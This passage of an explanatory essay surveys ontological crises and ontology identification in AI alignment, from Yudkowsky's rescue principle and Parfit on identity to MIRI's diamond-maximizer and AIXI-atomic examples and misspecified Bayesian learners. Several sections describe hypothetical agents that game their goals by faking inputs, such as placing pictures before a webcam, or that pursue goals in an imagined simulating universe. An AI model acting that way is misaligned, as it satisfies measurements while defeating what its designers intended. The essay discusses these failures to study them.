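Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, held that a better account of the world should "add up to moral normality", so that people's ordinary judgements of right and wrong mostly survive it. Dai gave two reasons for doubt. First, evolution shaped human desires without foresight or kindness, so people may be no better prepared for a new ontology than the robot was. Second, many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values. But the everyday picture of the world is a jumble of evolved shortcuts, and there may be no principled way to translate it. In that case, Dai suggested, nihilism might be a reasonable response.

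A commenter replied that the problem is an excess of possible translations, since countless goals stated in terms of particles would make the robot collect coins in an ordinary house. This removes the worry that no translation exists, but Dai's point about arbitrariness remains because someone still has to choose one.

Another commenter thought that people already have a translation from the physical world to judgements. The world acts on a person's brain to produce her picture of it, and that picture produces a judgement. Dai asked what the first step could be, given that it must work for every possible state of the world. The proposal is convincing for coins on a carpet, which a person can look at, but much less so for minds unlike any that people have dealt with. It would also count a perfect fake as a coin, much as an agent rewarded for a thermometer reading could be satisfied with a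 warm thermometer.

Around the start of 2019, Dai published a follow-up, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, which points out that human values have gaps even within the old world-view. For instance, Dai cannot say how good or bad an outcome is when it involves unimaginably many people. Translating values into the new world-view doesn't fill such a gap, because if the value of the old state is "I don't know", so is the value of the new state that corresponds to it. People also decide partly by habit, moral rules and roles such as "environmentalist". Someone who gives up a role in order to calculate consequences may lose values that only the role expressed.

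### Losing faith

The usual human example of an ontological crisis is a believer who loses faith in God. Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because the believer drops God from her world-view but keeps herself, other people and inanimate matter. Coming to describe the world in terms of particles would be a larger change.

Several commenters answered that the effect depends on how much of the believer's morality depended on God. One imagined a person who puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else and uses other considerations only to break ties. Without God, she would decide by those other considerations alone. Someone who derived every duty from the premise that people should do what God wants would have no premises left. Dai doubted that many believers are like this, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He added that the first believer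 would keep obeying as long as she gave God's existence any probability above zero, because the smallest chance of displeasing God would outweigh everything else.

Suppose a believer values going to church at 9, 8 for pleasing God and 1 for the company, and values visiting her sick sister at 5. She goes to church. After she loses her faith, church is worth only 1 to her, so she visits her sister instead. Dai is right that she has nothing to translate, since the company and her sister are still in her ontology at their old values, but the commenters are also right that removing one item can reverse a choice. A believer would have to work out afresh what she wanted only if all her values depended on God.

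### The rescue principle

Yudkowsky proposed a default rule in *Rescuing the utility function*, a 2016 article on the explanatory website Arbital. If something a person values turns out to consist of something else, she should by default feel the same way about what it consists of as she felt about the original.

In Yudkowsky's example, people value warmth for its own sake, so merely feeling warm would not satisfy them if the world were not warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One reaction is to despair that the universe contains no heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own. Yudkowsky recommends concluding instead that warm water still contains heat, and that people have learned what heat consists of.

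He argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a scientific finding but includes the value judgement that only the basic ingredients of the universe are worth caring about. Nobody reasons this way about socks, even though they are threads woven together. The despair arises because human emotions respond to the old picture, so imagining fast particles doesn't feel warm. People cannot rewire their emotions, but they can make a habit of imagining warmth when they think of the particles.

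Yudkowsky then compares three agents. The first loves warmth but does not know what to feel about particles. The second has erased all her feelings about warmth. The third values the motion of particles just as people used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent and have no wish to change, so the first cannot choose between their positions simply by wanting to be consistent.

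Yudkowsky admits this. He appeals instead to the confused agent's remaining feelings, which make it seem foolish to end up valuing nothing. He also suggests that she ask what she would have valued if she had always known what heat was. This question is helpful for heat, but less so where the knowledge would have changed her upbringing in other ways, since a child who grew up among copied minds might acquire values that the confused agent would reject.

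The principle answers Dai's worry about nihilism better than his worry about translation. Heat corresponds to one physical quantity, so the confused agent knows what to attach her feelings to. The Arbital article applies the same advice to happiness and moral responsibility, but grants that people may not yet know what these consist of. Until they know, they can avoid despair but have nothing definite to reattach their values to.

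### One category, two things

The article also considers someone who has always put the heat of fireplaces and chilli peppers in a single category of valuable warmth. A fire makes particles move faster, while a chilli contains a chemical that triggers the same nerves without warming anything. By default, both inherit the full value of warmth.

De Blanc's method treated the two kinds of jade the same way. Yudkowsky allows that a person might revise her feelings about chillies or fireplaces "by some non-default line of reasoning", but gives no procedure for it. An obvious first step is to ask why she valued warmth. If she wanted to survive cold nights, only the fireplace qualifies, but if she liked the sensation, the chillies do too.

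Sometimes a person builds a mistaken theory on top of a feeling. Suppose she believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good. When she learns that caloric does not exist, she could transfer her devotion to whatever resembles it most, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more appealing to "rewind" to her original liking for warmth and attach that to the motion of particles. He says the same about a person who believed that goodness is whatever God commands. She can go back to the moral feelings that the theory was meant to explain, instead of looking for the nearest thing to a god.

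Rewinding can go too far, though. Yudkowsky notes that opposition to slavery seems to have come partly from the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who gave up every conviction she had reached through a factual mistake might give up the belief that everyone has rights. Yudkowsky considers three policies without choosing among them: keeping moral theories unless doing so is an enormous stretch, distrusting those that came from fragile reasoning, and keeping only the original feelings.

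### Does it matter who survives?

The self was one of Dai's basic items. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person over time matters less than people believe. His later essay *The Unimportance of Identity*, which draws on the book, starts from the view that a person's existence consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts and experiences, with no separate soul.

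Parfit imagines surgeons who replace some proportion of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the patient survives. If they replace all of them, many people would say that he has died and a replica has taken his place. Somewhere in between, a few extra cells would have to make the difference between life and death, which is hard to believe. Nobody could find the dividing line by experiment, because whoever woke up would always think he was the patient. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question "Is it still him?" has no answer, and that "he survived" and "a replica replaced him" are two descriptions of the same events.

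Parfit argues that personal identity does not matter in itself. His first premise is that being the same person just consists in certain other facts, about physical and psychological continuity. His second is that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves. He thinks most of what matters is psychological, such as the links of memory and intention between different parts of a life.

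This can change a decision. In one of Parfit's cases, a partly paralysed man has an identical twin who is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons could graft the man's head onto his twin's healthy body. Suppose he values living on with paralysis at 5, recovery at 10 and death at 0. If he thinks identity is what matters, he may ask how likely it is that the person who wakes up will be him, and accept only if the probability is above 50%. Parfit thinks the man should accept, because he already knows what will happen and there is no further fact for that probability to measure. De Blanc's agent made a similar mistake about the third cell of its corridor.

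According to Parfit, the philosopher Mark Johnston reversed the argument, holding that survival itself can matter and that the continuities matter because they add up to survival. Johnston also objected that, if everything consists in facts about particles and no fact about particles matters in itself, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replied that he had in mind a closer relation than the one between particles and people. Anyone who knows the facts about continuity and understands the word "person" can work out the facts about identity, so only a choice of words is left. But nobody could work out all the important facts about a person from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English.

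The reply does not seem to answer Yudkowsky's heat example, because scientists needed experiments as well as knowledge of the word "heat" to discover what heat was.

In *Reasons and reductionism*, Johnston (1992) denied that ordinary concerns need a deeper fact behind them. If people's deepest practical concerns survive criticism, he wrote, the boundaries that go with them are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". In an interview with The ORB, he describes everyday concepts as rough generalisations that people use for ordinary cases, so he thinks intuitions about teletransportation reveal little about personal identity.

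Johnston's view is close to the rescue principle, because it holds that the parts of a familiar thing get their value from the whole. Parfit asks whether the parts merit that value. The difference hardly matters in ordinary life, where the same body and the same memories nearly always go together, and Johnston is right that nobody there has to revise anything. But the head graft separates the body from the memories. If concepts are only rough guides to ordinary cases, as Johnston says, the concept of a person is little help to the paralysed man, and he has good reason to look at the parts, as Parfit does.

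Parfit did not conclude that there are no people, and in *Experiences, subjects, and conceptual schemes* he withdrew his earlier claim that reality could be fully described without mentioning them. A category can therefore survive a change of theory, as phlogiston did not, and still lose the importance people gave it.

A finer ontology can also contain too many things to care about. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk, 2022) discusses "personites", which are like people but shorter-lived, such as the part of someone's life that ends next Friday. Johnston argued that personites cannot exist, because they would have the same moral status as people, which he found untenable. For instance, studying for an exam would burden personites that end before the results arrive. Kowalczyk draws on Johnston's earlier debate with Parfit to argue that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites do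 have that status.

### Does pain matter if the feeling is an illusion?

Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Illusionists hold that it only seems to exist, because introspection misrepresents processes in the brain. The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if this were true, nobody would ever have suffered.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies by rescuing the concept of pain. He argues that illusionists offer a new account of what pain is, and that this account assumes pain exists. He compares them to Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but not that people had seizures, and to the biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force without concluding that nothing was alive.

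François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks this may create a problem. In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), he imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable, cannot move or speak for an hour, and remembers nothing in the morning. Most people judge that this is bad because of how it feels. Zombie Piotr goes through the same brain processes without any phenomenal feeling, and his nights seem less bad. An illusionist who shares these intuitions has to conclude that all real pain is like Zombie Piotr's, and so is probably less bad than people thought. It could be just as bad only if its other features happened to make up exactly for the missing feeling, which Kammerer calls "an amazing coincidence".

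The practical effect would depend on what else has value. If only feelings mattered, and all of them mattered half as much, no choice would change, because halving every utility leaves the ranking of options the same. If knowledge also mattered, the ranking could change. An experiment that causes pain worth −10 and yields knowledge worth 8 is not worth doing, but it would be if the pain counted for only −5. Someone who accepted these figures and gave illusionism a probability above 40% would have to approve the experiment, since the pain's expected value would be above −8.

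Frankish rejects the intuition behind the argument. To imagine Piotr's pain, people remember a bad pain of their own and add the thought that it has a special inner quality. If illusionism is true, the remembered pain was the same kind as Zombie Piotr's, so the two cases differ only in the added thought. Frankish then asks readers to imagine the special quality alone, without the racing heart, the seized attention, the fear, the wish for relief or even the belief that one is in pain. He says he cannot imagine this, and has no intuition that it would be worse than the reactions without the quality. He thinks pain is bad because of the reactions.

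Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), raises a question that applies to rebinding in general. Suppose scientists find a brain process, F, that occurs exactly when people seem to feel conscious pain. People were sure that pain was bad because its badness seemed obvious whenever they attended to it. But they have learned that F is not at all as it seemed, so it is unclear why they should still trust their impression of its value. Kammerer grants that F might be bad anyway, but argues that people have lost their main reason to be so sure of it. He adds that other species will have processes that resemble F in some respects but not in others, and there may be no fact about whether these count as conscious, in which case sentience would be a poor basis for deciding which animals matter.

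Frankish answers that severe pain reliably makes people believe they are in a bad state, and that this reliability justifies the belief. That works only if the state really is bad, which is what Kammerer wants justified. Frankish's own thought experiment contains a better reply. If people hate pain because it overwhelms them and they want it to stop, their reason never depended on a theory of pain's inner nature, so the discovery doesn't undermine that reason. Kammerer's doubt is stronger against someone who objected to pain only because its badness seemed directly revealed.

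The debate has since widened beyond illusionism. In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) argues that a creature's moral standing may depend on what its mental states do, and relatively little on phenomenal consciousness. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, a reply to Leonard Dung's defence of sentience, Kammerer (2024) argues that every plausible physicalist theory of consciousness includes some degree of illusion. If so, many philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness must also explain why they trust their impression of its value.

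### Witches

Rescuing some categories would be disastrous. Parfit remarks that people are right to say there were "really no witches, only persecuted women". If a magistrate who wanted to punish witches learned that the accused were ordinary women, and he applied the default mechanically, he would feel about these women as he had felt about witches. Pointing to samples preserved the physician's preference for dephlogisticated air, but here it would make things worse, because the villagers could point to the women they meant.

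Rewinding gives a better answer. The magistrate hated witches because he believed they killed cattle and made children ill. Once he gives up that belief, he still cares about the cattle and the children but has no reason to harm the women.

The difference matters even while he is unsure. Suppose he thinks executing a witch with real powers would prevent harm worth 10, and executing an innocent woman would be a loss of 30. If his hostility rests on the harm, he should convict only when he is more than 75% sure that the accused has such powers. If he instead resolved to value the execution at 10 whatever "witch" turned out to mean, doubts about witchcraft could not change his verdict.

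Rescue is therefore a sound default only when a person's reason for valuing something still holds after they learn what that thing is. The magistrate's hatred fails this test, while a liking for warmth passes because it never depended on a theory of heat.

The test is harder to apply to a feeling that never had a reason. If the magistrate's hostility came from an inborn suspicion of outsiders, he would have no false belief to rewind past. Yudkowsky holds that people can then only give up the feeling or rescue it as best they can. He considers rescue the more appealing default, though other considerations may override it. To reject his suspicion, the magistrate would have to rely on other things he values, such as fairness to the accused, and the principle gives no rule for when those should take priority.

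## 2014 to 2017: how an agent could find diamonds in a model it has learned

A person who learns what heat is can hold her hand near a fire and work out which part of the new theory describes the heat she feels. A programmer may be unable to find the matching part of a machine's model of the world, because the machine may have built that model in a form nobody else can read. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, called this the problem of ontology identification. The problem is to find, within a model of the world, the ontology in which a goal was stated, and to determine which kinds of model make that possible. De Blanc's map started from an old model whose states the programmers understood. An agent that learns everything from its sensors may never have had such a model, so the problem can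 arise before any ontological crisis.

MIRI's standard example was diamond. In *Diamond maximizer*, an article for Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) set the task of describing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible with practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Each atom adds to the score for as long as it keeps those bonds. That time is measured by a clock that travels with the atom, which settles in advance the kind of relativity question that Armstrong had raised about pleasure.

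Under this definition, a tank of neopentane gas contains some diamond, because one in five of its carbon atoms is bonded to four other carbon atoms. This does no harm, because nearly every atom in a real diamond counts, so an agent seeking the highest score would still make diamonds. Yudkowsky required only that whatever gets the top score be something people would call diamond.

Diamond is a useful example because it is simple compared with human values, yet nobody could say how to make a machine pursue it. Complexity is therefore not the only reason human values are hard to give to a machine. To isolate the other difficulty, Yudkowsky proposed a version of the problem in which the agent runs on a computer outside the world's physics and meets no other agents like itself. He thought finding diamonds in the agent's model would then be the main remaining difficulty.

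### What AIXI would need to know

MIRI stated the problem in terms of AIXI, the ideal learner that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. For AIXI, a hypothesis is any computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and predicts its observations and rewards. Simpler programs start with more weight (Soares 2015, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*). A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

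AIXI then discards every program that has made a wrong prediction. For each sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, it averages the rewards that the surviving programs predict:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{M} w(M)\,R_M(a)$$

Here w(M) is program M's share of the remaining weight, and R_M(a) is the total reward M predicts for the action sequence a. AIXI performs the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and repeats the calculation. No real computer could run AIXI. A limited version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

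To make AIXI pursue diamonds, designers would have to replace R_M(a) with D_M(a), the amount of diamond that would exist if program M were right. They can read R directly because every program has to output it, but programs don't have to output D.

Suppose three programs have perfectly predicted the pictures from the agent's webcam. The first simulates atoms and marks each carbon atom with the number 6. The second runs the same simulation but scrambles its memory, so that no fixed number stands for carbon. The third, an example from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts the webcam's output. A rule that counts 6s works for the first program but gives meaningless results for the other two. To get an answer from the third, the rule would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even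 this would work only if the civilisation had already counted the diamonds around the webcam.

Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would fail in the same way as rewarding it for a thermometer reading, since the agent could put pictures in front of its webcam. Soares argues that no patch will fix this in every case, because an agent that maximises its inputs pursues the real goal only when that is the easiest way to get those inputs.

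Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since extended AIXI beyond rewards. Their agent can maximise any continuous utility function of its history, the full sequence of its actions and observations. This allows many more goals, but maximising the amount of diamond in the world is still not one of them. If a safe that the agent never opens contains a diamond in one possible world and glass in another, the agent's history is the same in both, so the utility function must assign both worlds the same value.

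### A universe of indivisible atoms

One response is to allow only hypotheses that the programmers can read. Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, an agent whose programmers know the physics of about 1900. Each of its hypotheses simulates, in a fixed format, a universe of indivisible atoms. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it has bonds to. The utility function can then easily calculate D by counting the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

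The programmers also supply a rule that converts simulated light at the webcam into predicted pictures. The agent updates its beliefs based on what it sees, estimates how much diamond each action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest estimate. This should work if the world consists of such atoms.

Real carbon atoms have parts, so experiments in nuclear and quantum physics will eventually give results that no simple arrangement of indivisible atoms can explain. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and would keep making diamonds. AIXI-atomic has no such hypothesis, so the simplest explanation available to it is that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

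AIXI measures complexity by the length of the program, and a huge computer can have a short description, so this hypothesis can win even though it sounds far too complicated. Suppose that describing the computer takes 1,000 extra bits. The hypothesis then starts out 2^1000 times less probable than a plain atomic universe. Suppose the agent then makes a series of yes-or-no observations that quantum physics predicts with certainty and the plain hypothesis gives even odds. After 1,000 observations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 1,020 the computer hypothesis is about a million times more probable.

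The agent will then try to create diamonds in the outer universe, where it thinks the computer is. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what this would look like. The corridor agent that blamed its wheels made the same sort of mistake, but its false theory was still about the corridor it was in. In AIXI-atomic's theory, everything its programmers care about is part of a simulation, which by the agent's definition contains no diamonds.

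### Zero probability and constant utility

Designers might try to help AIXI-atomic by letting it believe in other kinds of universe, so that it could accept quantum physics. But if they kept the same utility function, it would find no type-6 objects in a quantum universe, so it would give every outcome there the same utility. Arbital points out that this agent would behave exactly like the original.

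To see why, let C be the set of universes with indivisible carbon atoms, p their total probability, and k the constant utility of everything else. The expected utility of an option a is

$$EU(a) = p\,E[U \mid C, a] + (1-p)\,k$$

The last term is the same for every option, because nothing the agent does can change what kind of universe it is in. So the agent ranks its options by E[U | C, a], their expected utility if carbon atoms are indivisible. An agent that gives all other universes a probability of zero ranks the options the same way. Their rankings still match after further evidence, because it shifts probability among the universes in C by the same proportions for both agents.

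Suppose the universes in C have a total probability of one in a million, k is zero, and each gram of diamond is worth 1. The agent can build a factory that would make a billion tonnes of diamond in the quantum universe it almost certainly lives in. Or it can send a signal that achieves nothing there but would lead to one gram of diamond outside the atomic computer, if that computer exists.

| | Indivisible carbon (0.000001) | Anything else (0.999999) | Expected utility |
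|---|---|---|---|
| Build the factory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the signal | 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |

The agent sends the signal. It would do the same if the factory made a trillion tonnes, or if sending the signal destroyed every diamond on Earth. Reducing the millionth to a billionth wouldn't change the choice, because the signal would still score above zero. An agent that had restated its goal in terms of six-proton nuclei would value the factory at about 10¹⁵, the number of grams in a billion tonnes.

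This result holds only if the constant is exact. Suppose the rule for counting carbon occasionally misreads a quantum model and scores the factory 0.000002 higher than the signal. Because quantum models hold nearly all the probability, this tiny error outweighs the signal's advantage, and the agent builds the factory. This error happens to help, but another could just as easily favour something useless. Armstrong's worry about noise in a utility function is therefore especially serious for an agent whose real goal no longer applies to the world it believes in.

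Unlike AIXI-atomic, the agent with a constant utility can predict quantum experiments correctly. An examiner who tested only its physics would find nothing wrong.

Programmers today know about quantum physics, so they wouldn't build AIXI-atomic. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more basic. Soares notes that the world looked Newtonian to earlier scientists, and argues that a theory of intelligent learning should not assume that present physics is right. Arbital adds that a more ordinary problem would probably come first. Long before it discovered new physics, an agent might find a more efficient way to store what it already knew, and the programmers would no longer know which part of its model represented carbon.

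### Hypotheses that people can inspect

Arbital proposes a middle course between AIXI, whose hypotheses can have any contents, and AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are too narrow to include the truth. The agent would have a prior over hypotheses written in a language that can describe any computable world but is structured enough for people to read. One candidate is a language of objects, causes and categories. The hope is that the best hypothesis in such a language would already contain diamond as a category, perhaps far down a long list, and that a program could find it there.

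A rich language doesn't guarantee readable hypotheses. If it can describe any computation, it can also describe a computer running some unreadable program, as AIXI-atomic's language could. The proposal works only if the readable hypothesis is also the simpler one.

The designers would then need a way to pick out the right category. They could describe its structure and search for a match. Arbital's example of such a description is a thing with six parts of each of three kinds, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This fits carbon-12, which has six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, but excludes carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so designers who used this description would change the goal, perhaps without meaning to.

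Alternatively, the designers could show the agent pictures of diamonds and tell it to value whatever caused the pictures. But a picture has many causes, including the light, the camera and the photographer. Using pictures from many different cameras would help to rule some of these out. Arbital also warns of a problem it calls Christiano's hack. If the agent can model distant superintelligences, it may have to consider that they might be simulating agents like itself. They could affect what the agent takes to be the most probable cause of its pictures by choosing what to simulate.

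*OPINE-World* (2026) gives a small-scale example of what an inspectable model might look like. It presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules players have to discover. The agent describes in ordinary language the objects it has found, their types, how they are related and what the goal might be. It also writes Python code that predicts the effects of actions and calculates the reward. A person could read the list of types and check whether the reward refers to the right one. But games have few kinds of object, and their designers chose them. It is much harder to tell whether a description of the real world could be both readable and accurate enough to act on.

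### Several levels, and help from programmers

A practical agent would model the world at several levels of detail rather than entirely as atoms. According to Arbital, it would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when designing a reactor. If its goal referred to diamond as a hard, clear crystal, a discovery about nuclei might leave that level of the model unchanged. The agent would then only need to update the link between the crystal and its parts.

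When Arbital's page was written, nobody had a formal theory of how probabilities should work in such a model, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The page described a theory for just two levels as something that would be major progress. A goal defined only at the upper level can also be ambiguous. "Hard, clear crystal" could describe cubic zirconia, so the agent may need the atomic level to tell which crystals are diamonds.

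In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, Rao Pärnpuu argued that "ontology identification" covers many problems of different difficulty, each needing its own method. One group involves granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. The diamond example supports this view, because replacing "carbon atom" with "nucleus with six protons and its electrons" is fairly easy for someone who can read both models, while finding carbon in a scrambled program may be impossible.

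When an agent is unsure which category its goal refers to, it could ask its programmers. Arbital recommends this over having the agent maximise an average over the candidates. Suppose the agent is equally unsure whether "diamond" means diamond or cubic zirconia, and it can make either one tonne of diamond or three tonnes of zirconia. The average value is 0.5 for the diamond and 1.5 for the zirconia, so the agent makes only zirconia, with a 50% chance that nobody wanted it. Asking first would take almost no effort. De Blanc's φ produces averages of this kind whenever it splits a new state between old ones.

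But the agent also has to find the programmers in its model. If it defines a programmer partly in terms of carbon atoms, the discovery that made it unsure about diamonds could also make it unsure whom to ask, and the safeguard would then fail when the agent needed it.

A commenter on the Arbital page thought this difficulty was an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which the commenter considered a dead end even for diamonds. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to recognise one after a change in physics. The commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have come up with the same objection independently.

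This is a good reply to the worry about finding programmers. People didn't lose track of one another when physicists discovered the nucleus, because nobody had learned to recognise people by their atoms. Modern language models make the reply stronger, since they learn the word "diamond" together with much of what people have written about atoms and isotopes. However, the learning method now has to extend the concept to new cases as its designers would want. If it defines everything through perceptions, it may also bring back the webcam problem. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but thought MIRI had described it strangely.

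### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even an agent that finds carbon in its new model may have to decide what counts as carbon. Suppose its programmers had never heard of neutrons, and the agent discovers that most carbon nuclei have six neutrons but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds, so the agent has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts as a diamond.

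Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. When an atom decays, its four neighbours each lose a carbon bond, so they stop counting as diamond too. This gives an agent that wants diamond to last a reason to avoid carbon-14, but it doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as diamond before it decays. Yudkowsky's definition includes it only because he knew about neutrons and chose to allow any number of them.

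Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. Someone who has only dealt with humans and rocks can treat "person" as an indivisible category. Once she learns that minds have parts, she finds that chimpanzees have some of them. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no recursive language.

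Suppose an engineer has to restate "person" for a machine in terms of these parts. One rule might require a frontal cortex above a certain size, and another might require planning and empathy. Both include typical adult humans and exclude rocks, so they give the same result in every case the old category was used for. But they differ on chimpanzees, and even an engineer who knew everything relevant about chimpanzee brains would still have to decide how much chimpanzees matter in order to choose a rule.

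Either rule may also be too crude, because the first gives a chimpanzee no value and the second gives it the same value as a human. If a rescuer can save either one human or five chimpanzees, she should save the chimpanzees if each matters more than a fifth as much as the human. An engineer who picks between the two rules may never consider such intermediate values.

*implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, considers a hypothetical system that could learn to identify ontologies from a small set of human answers to factual questions. If doing so requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear where the system got the information about those values. One participant suggested that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find. That assumption is in doubt for carbon-14 and chimpanzees.

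Arbital suggests separating the part of the problem that may have a formal solution. An agent could first restate its goal so that it includes at least carbon-12, then identify the unclear cases and ask about them. This would let it make ordinary diamonds while the question of carbon-14 was still open. The approach is less satisfactory for chimpanzees, because people who leave them out until the question is settled may do them great harm.

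### Models that come from training

Developers train today's AI systems largely by rewarding accurate prediction, although these systems don't search through every possible program. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of the universal prediction that AIXI uses. They stress that a large gap remains between theory and practice. Still, such models share with AIXI the feature that worried MIRI, because training selects a model for its output and doesn't specify how it should represent the world.

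*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded play. It practised inside a model of the game that it had learned, not in the game itself. But unlike the physical world, Minecraft has software that labels every diamond, so anyone can check whether the agent has succeeded.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, an examiner can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. The guarantee becomes trivial for agents that handle only one-step goals. The reconstructed model gives the probability of moving from one state to another, so the examiner must already have a list of states, and the probabilities won't reveal which of those states contain diamonds.

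Soares thought it plausible that any detailed model of the real world would have some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point. If it had learned something like Newton's physics, it should have learned to predict these forces easily. Its force predictions were poor, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data the researchers used.

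Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on the board game Othello. They fitted each model to many small, artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the board position, then checked whether it treated identical positions alike and different positions differently. The models tended to rely on which moves were legal next rather than on the board itself. Two boards can allow the same moves but have different numbers of black pieces, so such a model might contain nothing suitable for defining a goal about black pieces. The researchers add that standard methods for reading a network's internal state can find several descriptions of the world without showing which one the network uses.

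Whether the concept is missing can depend on small design choices. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. The network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it did so badly. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Transformers that received a long stretch of an orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, much as Kepler had described orbits. Those that received only the most recent positions developed an internal representation of force, as in Newton's physics.

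The reason is that a planet's next position depends on its last two positions and its acceleration:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Here r is position, a is acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. A network given only the last two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which is determined by gravitational force, but a network given the whole ellipse doesn't need to. A designer whose goal mentioned force could therefore find force in the first network but not in the second, although both had learned to predict orbits.

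These results give some support to inspectable priors, because they show that designers can influence which concepts a model learns without programming them in. Liu and colleagues emphasise that their changes assume very little about gravity. But they could recognise force in the network because they already had Newton's equation to compare it with, and nobody has such an equation for a goal like protecting people.

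## Since 2018: why errors about categories go unnoticed

The orbit models in the last section predicted the motion of planets so accurately that their predictions did not reveal that they lacked the concept of force. Vafa and colleagues discovered this only because they thought to test for it. An agent that examines itself is in a worse position, because it uses its own model to judge how confident to be. LessWrong's page on ontological crises warns that changes in an AI's ontology "could go undetected until they go wrong".

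A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. An agent that learns only by conditionalisation cannot add the missing hypothesis, so it stays certain that one of its existing hypotheses is true, however badly they all fit the data. As more data arrive, it can become more confident in a false hypothesis.

### Berk's theorem

Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, such an agent's belief is confined in the long run to the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a modern version for much larger sets of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006).

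If d(θ) is the divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth per observation, and d* is the smallest divergence of any hypothesis on the list, then after n observations the agent's probability for θ is roughly proportional to

$$P(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^{*})}$$

where P(θ) is the probability it started with. Only the difference between d(θ) and d* appears in the formula. A hypothesis slightly worse than the best one loses out exponentially fast, whether the best one is nearly right or hopeless. The agent's final confidence therefore says nothing about how good its best hypothesis is.

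Suppose a machine tosses a coin 1,000 times and the results alternate between heads and tails. The agent studying it considers only the possibility that the tosses are independent, with a fixed probability of heads. At the start, it thinks every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Tosses seen | Estimated probability of heads | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
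| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The standard deviation measures the spread of the agent's belief, so by the end the agent is nearly certain that the coin is fair. It considers a 60% chance of heads about 700 million times less likely than a 50% chance. Yet the fair-coin hypothesis is useless for predicting this machine. The agent still gets one bit of surprise from every toss, while someone who knows the pattern can predict every toss after the first.

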